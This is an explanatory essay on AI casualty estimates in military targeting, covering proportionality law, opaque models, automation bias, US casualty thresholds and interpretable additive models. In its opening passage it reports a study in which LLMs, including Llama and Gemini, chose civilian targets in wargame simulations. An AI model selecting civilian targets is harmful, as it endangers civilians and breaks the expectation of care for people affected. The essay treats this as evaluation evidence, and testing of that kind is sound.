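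All three models chose civilian targets. Llama did so 3.47 times per simulation on average and Gemini 0.90 times. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so these were at least about 1.4 and 0.4 per cent of all choices. Developers can learn from such a test that a model is unfit for a task without knowing anything about its weights. The tests also have to be long enough. The average casualty value assigned to strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, which a test of only the first few turns would have missed.

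Drinkall, not the models, assigned these casualty values. Each kind of target has a fixed number based on the average of three historical cases: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. A model that bombed one bridge and one station would average 17.5, almost the same as Gemini's 17.6. The average therefore measures which targets a model chooses, not whether it can estimate how many people an attack would hurt. Drinkall also warns that the values ignore population density and the time of day.

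The models tested are also old, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 dating from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The test method will probably stay useful for longer than the results. A staff could run similar tests on a casualty estimator, for example by adding ten people to a building and checking that the estimate doesn't fall. Such tests can expose absurd behaviour, but if the estimate rises from six to nine, only real outcomes can show whether nine is right.

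### Which parts can earn trust through testing

Tested accuracy can best replace an explanation when a model predicts the physical effects of a weapon. Engineers can set off explosions on a range, measure the blast and compare it with the model's prediction. They can repeat rare and dangerous cases as often as the budget allows, without waiting for a war. If a blast model passes enough of these tests under the relevant conditions, a commander probably loses little by not having an explanation. Commanders already take the blast radius in weapon-effects tables on trust.

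A model's head counts can also be tested for accuracy, by comparing them with counts on the ground or with long observation of the same buildings. This can be done even when a strike is cancelled, because the building is still standing, which removes most of the selection problem. But the results go out of date quickly. After people flee or a phone network fails, a commander needs to know which data the count relies on and how old they are, even if the model was accurate last month.

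Estimates of the share of occupants hurt can only be tested properly against real strikes, and so can any single model that goes straight from images to a casualty figure. The public evidence doesn't support relying on a track record alone for either. Imperfect outcome data can still be enough to reject a model. If it predicted two casualties and investigators confirm 30, any victims they missed would only make the error larger. If they confirm two, the model may have been right, or investigators may have missed other victims.

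## What the law asks a commander to judge

The proportionality rule requires someone to forecast the civilian harm from an attack, decide how much military advantage the attack would bring, and judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to that advantage. A damage model does only the first of these, so even a perfectly accurate casualty estimate would leave most of the legal decision to the commander.

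Suppose a model predicts six civilian casualties for a strike on a bridge. An enemy column is about to cross the bridge tonight to relieve a besieged garrison, so destroying it first may decide the battle. By tomorrow the column will have crossed, and the bridge will matter much less. The estimate will still be six because the same people live nearby, but a strike that would have been lawful before the crossing may no longer be.

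In his Lieber Institute article, Sullivan accepts that AI systems may be able to forecast civilian harm very accurately. He thinks military advantage is harder because it depends on the wider strategy and on how much commanders value each goal, and both keep changing. In support, he cites Canada, which wants commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what the attack will contribute, and Germany, which holds that nobody can calculate military advantage in the abstract.

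The treaty doesn't define "excessive". *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) reports that experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2016 to clarify the term made little progress. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty suggests that extensive civilian losses are unlawful however large the military advantage, but critics say this misreads the text.

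Researchers have nevertheless built a computational model of the whole comparison, which Vestner describes. It assigns numbers to the expected harm and advantage, factors in probabilities, and weights each value by its relative importance. In a simplified example with invented numbers, destroying the bridge is worth 10 points and has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the advantage is 8. Six civilian casualties are expected. If each counts for 1 point, the harm is 6 and the strike is acceptable. If each counts for 1.5 points, the harm is 9 and the strike is excessive. No data on past strikes can show which weight is right. A model could learn the weights that past commanders seem to have used, but that wouldn't show that their decisions were lawful.

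### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by the "reasonable military commander" standard. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied a version of it to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The test was whether a sensible, adequately informed person in the attacker's position, using the available information properly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

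To satisfy this test, a commander's belief must be reasonable as well as honest. A commander who sincerely believes that a market is empty at noon still fails the test if no competent officer would have shared that belief. The rule concerns what the commander had reason to expect before the attack, so an attack can be unlawful even if nobody dies. Kwik and Van Engers explain that the law doesn't penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith but were wrong because of an accident or a reasonable mistake.

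Two reasonable commanders can still disagree about the same strike, and governments seem content with that. Vestner writes that states tend to favour a standard that is at least partly subjective, and he quotes the US Law of War Manual's statement that judging excessiveness "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis".

The relevant information includes what the commander could reasonably have found out. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets (quoted in Wolf, 2025, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*). So a commander can't make an expectation reasonable by declining to ask questions.

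In the earlier phone outage example, the model estimates 1.2 casualties because most of the phones in the building have lost their connection. A commander who knows about the outage and knows that the model counts phones can't reasonably expect 1.2 casualties, but one who knows neither, and had no way of learning either, probably can. The case is harder when the commander knows about the outage but doesn't know that the model counts phones. Whether it is reasonable to expect 1.2 then depends on whether a careful officer would have asked what the model relies on, and perhaps on whether anyone could have answered.

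The proportionality rule binds even states that have not ratified Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel, because it is also part of customary law. Few dispute that lawyers must judge the decision from the commander's position before the attack, or that people remain responsible when they use software. But no treaty specifies what a commander must understand about a model. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that the law does not explicitly ban opaque AI, and they don't expect a new treaty soon. No international court appears to have ruled on a strike that relied on a learned casualty estimate, so for now there are only scholars' opinions on how the reasonable-commander standard applies to such estimates.

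### Why an opaque estimate may fall short

The legal argument against opaque estimates starts from the requirement that the commander's expectation be reasonable. According to this argument, a commander can form a reasonable expectation only if they can weigh how old and how reliable the underlying information is, and whether it fits the building being targeted. An opaque estimate doesn't allow that, so a commander who relies on one alone falls short of what the law requires, even if the estimate turns out to be right.

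Sullivan argues that whether an attack was lawful often depends on the reasons the attacker gives for it, and a commander who doesn't know what went into an output has few reasons to give. He also argues that the duty of constant care requires awareness of the situation, including the original assessment of civilian harm and the fact that conditions change. But his main objection to black boxes under the proportionality rule is that a commander can't see how the system has weighed harm against advantage. A casualty estimator doesn't do that weighing, so this objection largely doesn't apply to it.

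Kwik and Van Engers start from the wording of the treaty, where phrases such as "may be expected to cause" and "anticipated" imply that someone can foresee what an attack will do. The user of a fully opaque weapon can't foresee how it will behave, so Kwik and Van Engers think a state arguably cannot use such a weapon and still comply with the law.

They make this argument only for physical weapons, and it is weaker for digital decision aids. If a drone's targeting software is opaque, perhaps nobody can predict what the drone will hit. An opaque casualty estimator undermines one forecast of the harm, but it doesn't change how the bomb behaves, and the staff can still fill in the worksheet. The argument fully applies to an estimator only if the staff has abandoned every other way of estimating the harm.

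Kwik and Van Engers also ask fairly little of the commander, who needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation". They consider it unrealistic to expect a technical analysis when lives are at stake. It would probably be enough for the commander to know how the inputs affect the output and to be warned about weaknesses that engineers found during design or in the legal review before use.

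Their example of what happens without such warnings is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A main cause was that its developers hadn't looked hard enough for weaknesses in the design, so the operators didn't know about them. For the head-count model, an adequate warning could be one sentence telling the staff not to use it when the phone network is down.

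Some legal scholars also want commanders to understand the basics of how the system works and why it produced a particular output. Few neural networks would meet that demand, because current explanation methods can't reliably give the reason for a particular output. Commanders can much more easily learn what data the model uses and when it fails, and knowing this would be enough to prevent the error in the phone outage.

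A model's opacity could also protect the people who use it. If commanders are judged only on the information reasonably available to them, and nobody can extract the model's reasons, a commander may claim that those reasons weren't available. Kwik and Van Engers warn that high opacity could shield users and designers from criminal responsibility by keeping them ignorant. They cite the International Criminal Court's rule that a defendant must have known that the violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a commander knew this if he or she had seen only an estimate of 1.2 civilian casualties. But a state's legal duties don't depend on whether a court can convict an individual. The officials who chose the model may also have known that nobody could check its reasons.

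### Four replies

Commanders already accept the blast radius, and much else that specialists tell them, without checking it themselves. If that reliance is reasonable, the law can't require a commander to check the basis for every number.

Commanders already rely on specialists and tables without tracing every calculation, but they can still learn what an estimate covers and when not to trust it. If a commander asks whether a head count includes the 15 people who arrived last week, an analyst can find out. A table's entries are fixed, and a known office is responsible for them. A commander could learn the same things about a learned blast model that engineers have tested on a range, but not about a head-count model with secret inputs. The use of specialists and tables therefore shows that a commander needn't be able to trace every calculation, but it doesn't show that a commander can do without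 knowing what an estimate is based on.

Another reply is that the law doesn't prescribe any particular form of knowledge. The treaty never mentions explanations, and some scholars read its rules on precautions as requiring a certain analysis, which a machine might one day perform as well as a person. But that analysis would still have to use the available information, such as a patrol's report of the new arrivals. So even if the law doesn't require human judgement, a person or another part of the system must know whether the model's inputs already include them.

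A third reply is that civilians may be better off with an accurate black box. Suppose the worksheet misses half the crowded houses in a district and a learned model misses only a fifth. A commander who ignores the model because nobody can explain it is choosing the worse source of information, which a reasonably well-informed person might not do.

The duty to take precautions could require the staff to consult the model. Wolf argues that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the burden on the military. He writes about verifying targets, but the treaty uses the same word, "feasible", for precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. If the model is already installed, running it takes almost no time or effort, so even a modest gain in accuracy could justify using it.

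This is a good argument for using the model alongside other sources, and the case against opaque estimates concerns reliance on the model alone. The direction in which the two estimates differ also matters. A commander should have stronger grounds for accepting a lower number from the model than for investigating a higher one. If the worksheet gives six and the model gives 18, the staff loses little by looking again. But if the model gives 1.2, a commander who approves a strike that would have been unacceptable at six has given up a safeguard on the basis of an unexplained number.

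Vestner goes further, claiming that AI will make the law of targeting itself more objective. He argues that software needs precise parameters, so armed forces will have to turn the law's vague terms into numbers. Statistical certainty at levels set in advance would then probably replace the good faith of a reasonable commander. For example, a military might decide that 80 per cent certainty about a target leaves no legal doubt. It might treat a precaution as unfeasible if the precaution conflicts with military needs and has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing harm. Vestner expects these definitions to influence decisions made without AI too.

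This prediction about how armed forces will behave has partly come true for forecasts of harm. Vestner notes that collateral damage estimation already expresses civilian harm as a number, and that the American program DCiDE can predict an area's type of population from the types of vehicles there. But a military that put a number on "excessive" would be making a policy choice, like the choice between 1 and 1.5 points per casualty. Vestner also acknowledges that states may avoid agreeing on common numbers because vague law leaves them more freedom.

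The claim fits hand-written rules better than black boxes. If a military writes down an 80 per cent threshold, a lawyer can read it and object that it is too low. A neural network trained on past decisions may behave as if it had such a threshold, although nobody chose it or wrote it down. Its outputs would then be more uniform, but the legal standard would be no clearer.

Scholars also disagree about whether the law works by thresholds at all. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) criticise the common idea that an attacker must simply be "certain enough", arguing that a single threshold doesn't reflect how targeting works in practice.

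### Two meanings of six casualties

In an invented example, a model estimates six casualties for each of two strikes. One is on a house where 20 people are almost certainly at home, and about 30 per cent of them would be hurt. The other is on a hall that is usually empty but has a 5 per cent chance of holding 120 people, all of whom would be hurt.

| | House | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| People present | 20, almost certainly | 120 with a 5% chance, otherwise none |
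| Expected casualties | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 0.05 × 120 = 6 |
| Most likely result | About six | None |
| Worst case | 20 | 120 |

A commander should respond to these strikes differently. At the hall, the obvious precaution is to look inside, or to wait until any gathering would have ended. Suppose a drone needs 20 minutes to check the hall, would detect a gathering nine times out of ten, and never raises a false alarm. If the commander strikes only when the drone detects nobody, the expected number of casualties is

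$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 120 = 0.6$$

The check therefore avoids 5.4 expected casualties. At the house, the drone would only confirm that 20 people are there, and the estimate would still be six. To lower it, the commander would have to choose a smaller weapon, a different aimpoint or a time when the residents are out.

On Wolf's account of feasibility, the law could therefore require the 20-minute check at the hall but not at the house, even if the delay causes the same military disadvantage. A commander who sees only the estimate of six can't tell which situation applies, and needs to know where the number comes from to take the right precautions.

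The worksheet handles this case better than a single average does. If the staff knows that the hall hosts gatherings, all 120 people appear in the special-events column. A network trained to minimise average squared error tends to predict the mean, which is six. This is partly a problem with the output format, since even a black box could report a 5 per cent chance of 120 casualties. But if an opaque model reports only the mean, the commander can't infer the possible gathering from it.

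It is less clear how the proportionality rule should treat the hall. The treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but it doesn't specify whether that means the average result, the most likely one or the worst plausible one. For the hall, these are six, zero and 120. If lawyers counted only harm that is more likely than not, they would ignore the 5 per cent chance of hitting a crowd of 120, which a commander should clearly consider. Schmitt and Schauss's objection to a single threshold seems persuasive here. Commanders can take precautions without resolving this dispute, because checking the hall makes sense on any of these readings.

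The grounds for an estimate still matter after the commander approves an attack. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. If the commander knows that the estimate assumes the hall is empty after eight in the evening, a pilot's report of lights and parked cars there at nine is a reason to stop. A commander who knows only that the estimate is six may not realise that the report affects it.

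When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the staff can cut a supply route by destroying either a northern or a southern bridge. A phone-based model estimates three casualties in the north and 1.2 in the south, where the phone network has failed. With working phones, it would have estimated six in the south. The staff would choose the southern bridge to protect civilians, but would expose twice as many people to harm as by attacking the northern one.

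### Harm that a casualty figure leaves out

The proportionality rule also covers damage to civilian objects. If every resident has left an apartment block, a model can correctly estimate zero casualties for a strike that would leave 40 families without a home to return to. The destroyed homes count under the rule, but it is less clear whether the families' displacement counts separately, because the treaty doesn't mention it. Neither the model's estimate nor the worksheet's casualty total includes displacement, so the commander has to consider it separately.

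Other harm comes days or weeks later. In *Deciding under algorithms*, a March 2026 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, independent legal researcher Geairon argues that the worst consequences of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from long disruptions to connected services. (The post is not an ICRC position.) When electricity fails, pumps stop and hospitals lose power, and damage to roads and markets makes it hard for people to get food.

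Geairon gives, among other examples, an electrical substation that supplies both military facilities and civilians. Without a model, a staff might recognise that hospitals and water pumps could lose power but have little idea for how long. A simulation of the grid could estimate the length of the blackout and show which areas would lose water. This is an advantage over a casualty worksheet, which does not count people who fall ill after drinking from a river.

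A casualty figure can leave out later harm to civilians. Suppose a strike on the substation at three in the morning would hurt nobody in the explosion, but the substation powers pumps that supply water to 50,000 people. If engineers can repair it in two days, stored water may be enough. If repairs take three weeks, families may have to use contaminated water and the hospital's generators may run out of fuel. A model that counts only people hurt by the explosion predicts zero casualties in both cases. The commander also needs the expected repair time and what that estimate is based on, such as whether spare transformers are available.

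Geairon writes that militaries already use machine-learning tools to project direct and indirect effects, but names no damage-estimation tool that does this and acknowledges that the military uses and technical details are largely undocumented in public. Better evidence comes from civilian grid operators and disaster planners, who use similar models. Forecasting these effects is harder in war. Geairon points out that data often omit improvised repairs, alternative networks and the informal routes people use to reach food or medical care. These omissions could make a forecast too pessimistic if an improvised repair restores power early, or hide serious harm if a strike closes an informal route that the model doesn't include.

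Harm to schools is hard to judge for a similar reason. A strike on a military target next door may close a school for months, and the neighbourhood may also lose a community centre or a temporary shelter. Geairon expects that analyses focused on immediately measurable harm will underestimate these effects. A better casualty model wouldn't help, because these effects aren't casualties.

According to Geairon, the law requires attackers to consider such indirect effects. Many lawyers agree that foreseeable indirect harm counts, but they disagree about how far along the chain of effects a commander must look. A hospital that loses power on the night of an attack is an easier case than a child who leaves school without qualifications years later.

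Models may change what counts as foreseeable. Once a simulation shows that a strike would cut off water for three weeks, the commander can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, and Geairon expects AI to raise the standard of diligence in this way. But if the model leaves out the water supply, a staff may mistake an estimate of zero casualties for a forecast of no civilian harm. To avoid that mistake, the commander has to know that the estimate covers only people hurt by the explosion.

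## How a number shapes the decision it informs

A commander may know exactly what a casualty estimate covers and still give it too much weight. Suppose the phone-based model predicts 1.2 casualties during the outage, and a patrol then reports lights in the windows. The commander could doubt the model because of the report, or could assume the estimate already accounts for it and approve the strike.

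### Automation bias, anchoring and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as when a commander approves the strike because of the estimate of 1.2. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, nobody looks at the courtyard because the software that should detect new arrivals hasn't flagged any.

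People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Anchoring is the pull of an initial number on later judgments. It doesn't require trust in machines, since a colleague's guess can have the same effect. Suppose the estimate of six assumes 20 people in the building, and the commander learns that the model missed 15 more. With a casualty factor of 0.3, the estimate should rise to 35 × 0.3 = 10.5. A commander who notices the error but moves only halfway from six to 10.5 ends up at 8.25, which is still too low.

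Staff can follow a model without being biased towards it. If a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the staff alone would be right in 60, following the model every time leads to 20 errors instead of 40. Those 20 errors suggest automation bias only if the staff ignored signs of trouble, such as the phone outage, or didn't check for them when they should have. A casualty estimator's success rate may be unknown, so it is hard to tell how much reliance is too much.

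### Dorsey's argument

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey thinks that commanders who rely on numbers may stop considering whatever the numbers leave out. Her policy note for an international commission on military AI, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), starts from the view that commanders have to judge proportionality in context. Decision-support systems turn parts of that context into numbers, quickly and for many targets. A commander who considers only those numbers could approve an attack that the calculation seems to justify but the law forbids.

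Dorsey documents that militaries expressed parts of this judgment as numbers before they adopted AI. Her examples include casualty models, blast radii, risk matrices and casualty thresholds. She also cites reports that several militaries now use AI systems in targeting. She infers from research on how people work with machines that these systems risk weakening commanders' judgment, but accepts that the same tools can help protect civilians.

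The effect of a casualty estimate depends on what the commander would have considered without it. If the commander would have thought carefully about who lives nearby, an estimate of six may cut that thinking short. But it makes a commander who would hardly have thought about civilians consider at least those six. The effect also depends on whether the commander can tell what the estimate leaves out. Someone reading a worksheet can see that it has no row for the street outside, but an opaque model's estimate doesn't show what was omitted.

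### Casualty thresholds

US forces used casualty thresholds for well over a decade before dropping them, which makes their history a useful test of Dorsey's argument. If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the threshold, the commander had to ask a higher authority, sometimes the defence secretary or the president. The threshold determined who could approve a strike, not whether the harm would be excessive. A strike expected to kill one civilian could still be unlawful if it achieved almost nothing.

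Some accounts say thresholds were introduced in 2011, but US forces already used a limit of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defense Daily reports that commanders began using numerical limits after October 2001 and that these had become known as non-combatant casualty cut-off values by 2011, which explains the later date.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the cell operating Predator drones in 2001, traces the limits on civilian casualties to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but the general in charge held fire and Omar drove away. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, so that a general could answer such an objection by saying that the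 limit was six and there were only four.

The threshold for most targets was zero during much of the Obama administration, until new rules relaxed it at the end of 2016. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using thresholds in 2018 because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The account of how their use began relies on Gersten's memory.

If Gersten is right, commanders wanted thresholds partly to make strikes easier to approve. He says drones created the demand for a number by giving people more time to watch a target and letting lawyers far away join the discussion. His account complicates the idea that militaries turn to numbers because they have too little time.

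A threshold makes small differences between estimates important. Take the two-storey building from the worksheet example, with 800 square metres of floor, 5 people per 100 square metres and a casualty factor of 0.3, and suppose the threshold is five. If the analyst judges that 45 per cent of the floor lies inside the circle, the estimate is

$$\frac{360}{100} \times 5 \times 0.3 = 5.4$$

which the analyst rounds up to six, so the strike needs higher approval. At 40 per cent the result is 4.8, which rounds up to five, and the local commander decides. The worksheet records this share in steps of 5 per cent, so the smallest possible change in one visual judgment changes who approves the strike.

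A staff that wants to avoid delay can get the estimate below the threshold by moving the aimpoint, which may protect people, or by choosing the lower share, which reduces the estimate without protecting anyone. A reviewer with the worksheet can see which the staff did. If a learned model gives 4.8, the reviewer can't tell whether a retrained version with the same accuracy would have given 5.4. The higher command may never review the estimate, because it is below the threshold.

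Exceeding the threshold didn't necessarily change the decision. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten was a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State. He told Defense Daily that he had woken General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a threshold of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Having to call may still have affected which strikes went ahead, because Gersten may have called only about strikes he could defend, and nobody knows how many others the requirement discouraged.

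People who have worked with or studied thresholds disagree about their value. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch says that without a threshold, or something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to better outcomes for civilians. The article gives no figures, and commanders may have set low thresholds mainly in campaigns where they expected less urban fighting. David Deptula, a retired general, argues that the threshold of zero prolonged the war against the Islamic State and so gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

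Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the Iraq invasion, says his team used historical census figures to estimate how many people were present. He doubts that a casualty threshold is of much use if nobody can trust the estimate. The same doubt applies to an untested black-box model. Removing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because US analysts still learn to fill in the casualty worksheet and commanders can still anchor on its total.

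### Experiments on reliance

Researchers have tested how much people defer to machines, mostly in tasks that are easier to score than casualty estimates. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less competent.

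People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. How the aid's competence was described also had an effect, so an officer who sees the word "validated" next to an estimate may trust it more, even if the validation was done under different conditions.

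The experiment doesn't show that a short course on AI makes officers worse at using it, because it didn't randomly assign people their level of knowledge. People who had learned a little about AI on their own may already have been more enthusiastic about it. The survey also predates much of the public's experience with modern AI systems.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 completed the survey. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to biased reliance than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and their trust in the algorithm matched its performance better.

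This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, although they say they can't prove this. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the public answered about two years or more before the cadets did, and many people got used to AI chatbots and their mistakes in between. The samples are also modest. If each respondent gave one answer and about half made a given error, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between the groups.

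The results apply only partly to a targeting staff. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a commander often sees the estimate first. The experiment therefore measures how far advice changes an existing opinion, and anchoring may be stronger when there isn't one. The cadets could also check the advice against the aircraft in the picture, but nobody can check a casualty estimate by looking at a building.

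A staff also works as a group, so lawyers and analysts may catch an error that one person would miss, or each may assume that someone else has checked. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the Patriot friendly-fire accidents of 2003. A survey of individuals wouldn't detect this kind of over-reliance because it is part of a unit's routine.

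More accurate models can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an older review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors from over-relying on an aid when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But people using a more accurate model may still make fewer wrong decisions overall. Suppose one model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its users catch half the errors, so ten get through. Another is wrong in one case out of 100 and its users catch only a tenth of its errors, so on average 0.9 get through. The second model is far better unless its rare errors are much worse, such as counting a crowded hall as empty.

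### Explanations and wrong estimates

An explanation could help a commander reject a wrong estimate, for example by showing that it depends on phone signals during an outage. But it could also make every estimate look more carefully prepared, so that the commander accepts more of them, whether or not they are correct. The two surveys varied who gave the advice and how competent the adviser seemed, but not how the adviser explained it, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

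Suppose a model is right about 80 strikes and wrong about 20. Suppose also that the staff finds the right estimate whenever it rejects a wrong one, but substitutes a wrong estimate whenever it rejects a right one. A test would have to measure both effects.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right estimates accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong estimates accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
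| Final estimates that are right (of 100) | 70 | 78 |

Explanations raise the staff's overall accuracy here from 70 to 78, but the staff also accepts four more of the model's errors. If those errors are mostly underestimates for crowded buildings, civilians may be worse off. A study that reported only the rise in accuracy would hide the extra accepted errors. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader can recognise the flaw, and a commander who doesn't know about the outage may find "few active phones" convincing.

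### Less time for each decision

Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days this used to take.

Faster software could give commanders more time to think. A Pentagon official quoted in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) said staff previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Civilians might benefit if commanders spent the saved time examining each strike, but using it to approve more strikes may leave each one with less attention than before.

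Suppose it takes ten minutes to find out whether a head count relies on a failed phone network. An officer who reviews 12 estimates in a ten-hour shift has 50 minutes for each and can make the check, but an officer who reviews 120 has only five minutes for each and can't. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Both statements can be true when a human approves every strike but the officer reviewing the estimates has no time to make this check.

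Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as Chapa, who had earlier argued that users need some knowledge of how deep learning works.

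The hearing covered military AI in general, and the warning is expert judgment, not a measurement of how long commanders spend on an estimate. Kahn and colleagues think early claims that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge Lavender's targets were probably incorrect. They also think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more time per target wouldn't have helped much without a stricter rule on the confidence required.

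### How consistent commanders are without a model

Dorsey's concern about contextual judgment would carry more weight if that judgment were reliable. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested it in *Unreliable Protection* (2020) by asking people how many civilian casualties would be acceptable in attacks on legitimate military targets. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the sample included 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 military officers, and people with no expertise.

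Statman and colleagues examined whether people agreed with one another, responded to relevant factors and resisted biases. Unlike laypeople, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

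The disagreement was about how much harm is acceptable, not how much an attack would cause. Suppose one officer would accept up to three casualties for a target and another would accept 30. If both receive a perfectly accurate estimate of six, the first refuses the strike and the second approves it. The study is therefore a reason to doubt unaided judgments of proportionality, but it doesn't show that a learned model would make them more consistent.

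An estimate can still restrain a commander. Anyone who approves a strike with an estimate of six civilian casualties has to accept that people will probably be hurt, and a superior can ask why the target was worth it. An opaque estimate may be a weaker restraint, because a commander who wants to strike can dismiss an estimate of 18 on the grounds that nobody can explain it, but has little reason to ask for an explanation when the estimate is 1.2.

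## Designing estimates that a commander can question

A commander would find it harder to dismiss an estimate of 18 civilian casualties, or to accept one of 1.2 without question, if the estimate came with reasons the commander could check. Explanations generated after the model has made its estimate are too unreliable to provide those reasons, so engineers would have to design the model to provide them. Six designs attempt this. The evidence for them comes from civilian tasks and invented cases, because nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on real casualty estimates.

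### Models simple enough to read

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how each input changes the output. For a head count, the obvious candidate is an additive model:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $y$ is the prediction, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that training fits for one input. In the simplest version $g(y) = y$, so each curve contributes a number of people. Suppose the baseline is 2, ten active phones add 12, the floor area adds 4 and the late hour adds 2. The estimate is then 20 people. If the phone network fails and only two phones remain active, the phone curve contributes −2. The estimate drops to 6, and anyone can see that the phones account for the whole change.

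The fault is easier to see than to repair. If the analyst deletes the phone term, the estimate is 8 people, which is still far too low, because the floor-area curve was fitted together with a phone curve that accounted for most of the estimate. The staff would need a second model fitted without phone data.

If $g$ is the logarithm, the contributions multiply instead of adding up. The worksheet formula has this form, since $\log 20 + \log 0.3 = \log 6$. An additive model can therefore keep the structure that analysts already know and learn only the curves.

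In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects as a myth the usual objection to readable models, that they must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as floor area. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A learned list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, had similar error rates on data from a Florida county. In another project, on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

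Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon effect. If the data allow many models of about the same accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. So the effect that makes rankings of inputs unstable may also make readable models easier to find. She offers this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that a simple model of similar accuracy exists for any particular dataset.

Newer evidence supports her on tabular data, with exceptions. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on 430 datasets, and found neither consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. A strike dataset would be small, which favours the additive model, but a population dataset could be very large. *Target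 leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an additive model and 0.8440 for the best black box when screening for heart disease from survey answers.

Some readable models predict much better than others. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, while the best black box scored 0.638. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.634. On another dataset, it scored 0.878 and the best black box 0.942. A contractor who tests only logistic regression could wrongly conclude that any readable model will score far below a black box.

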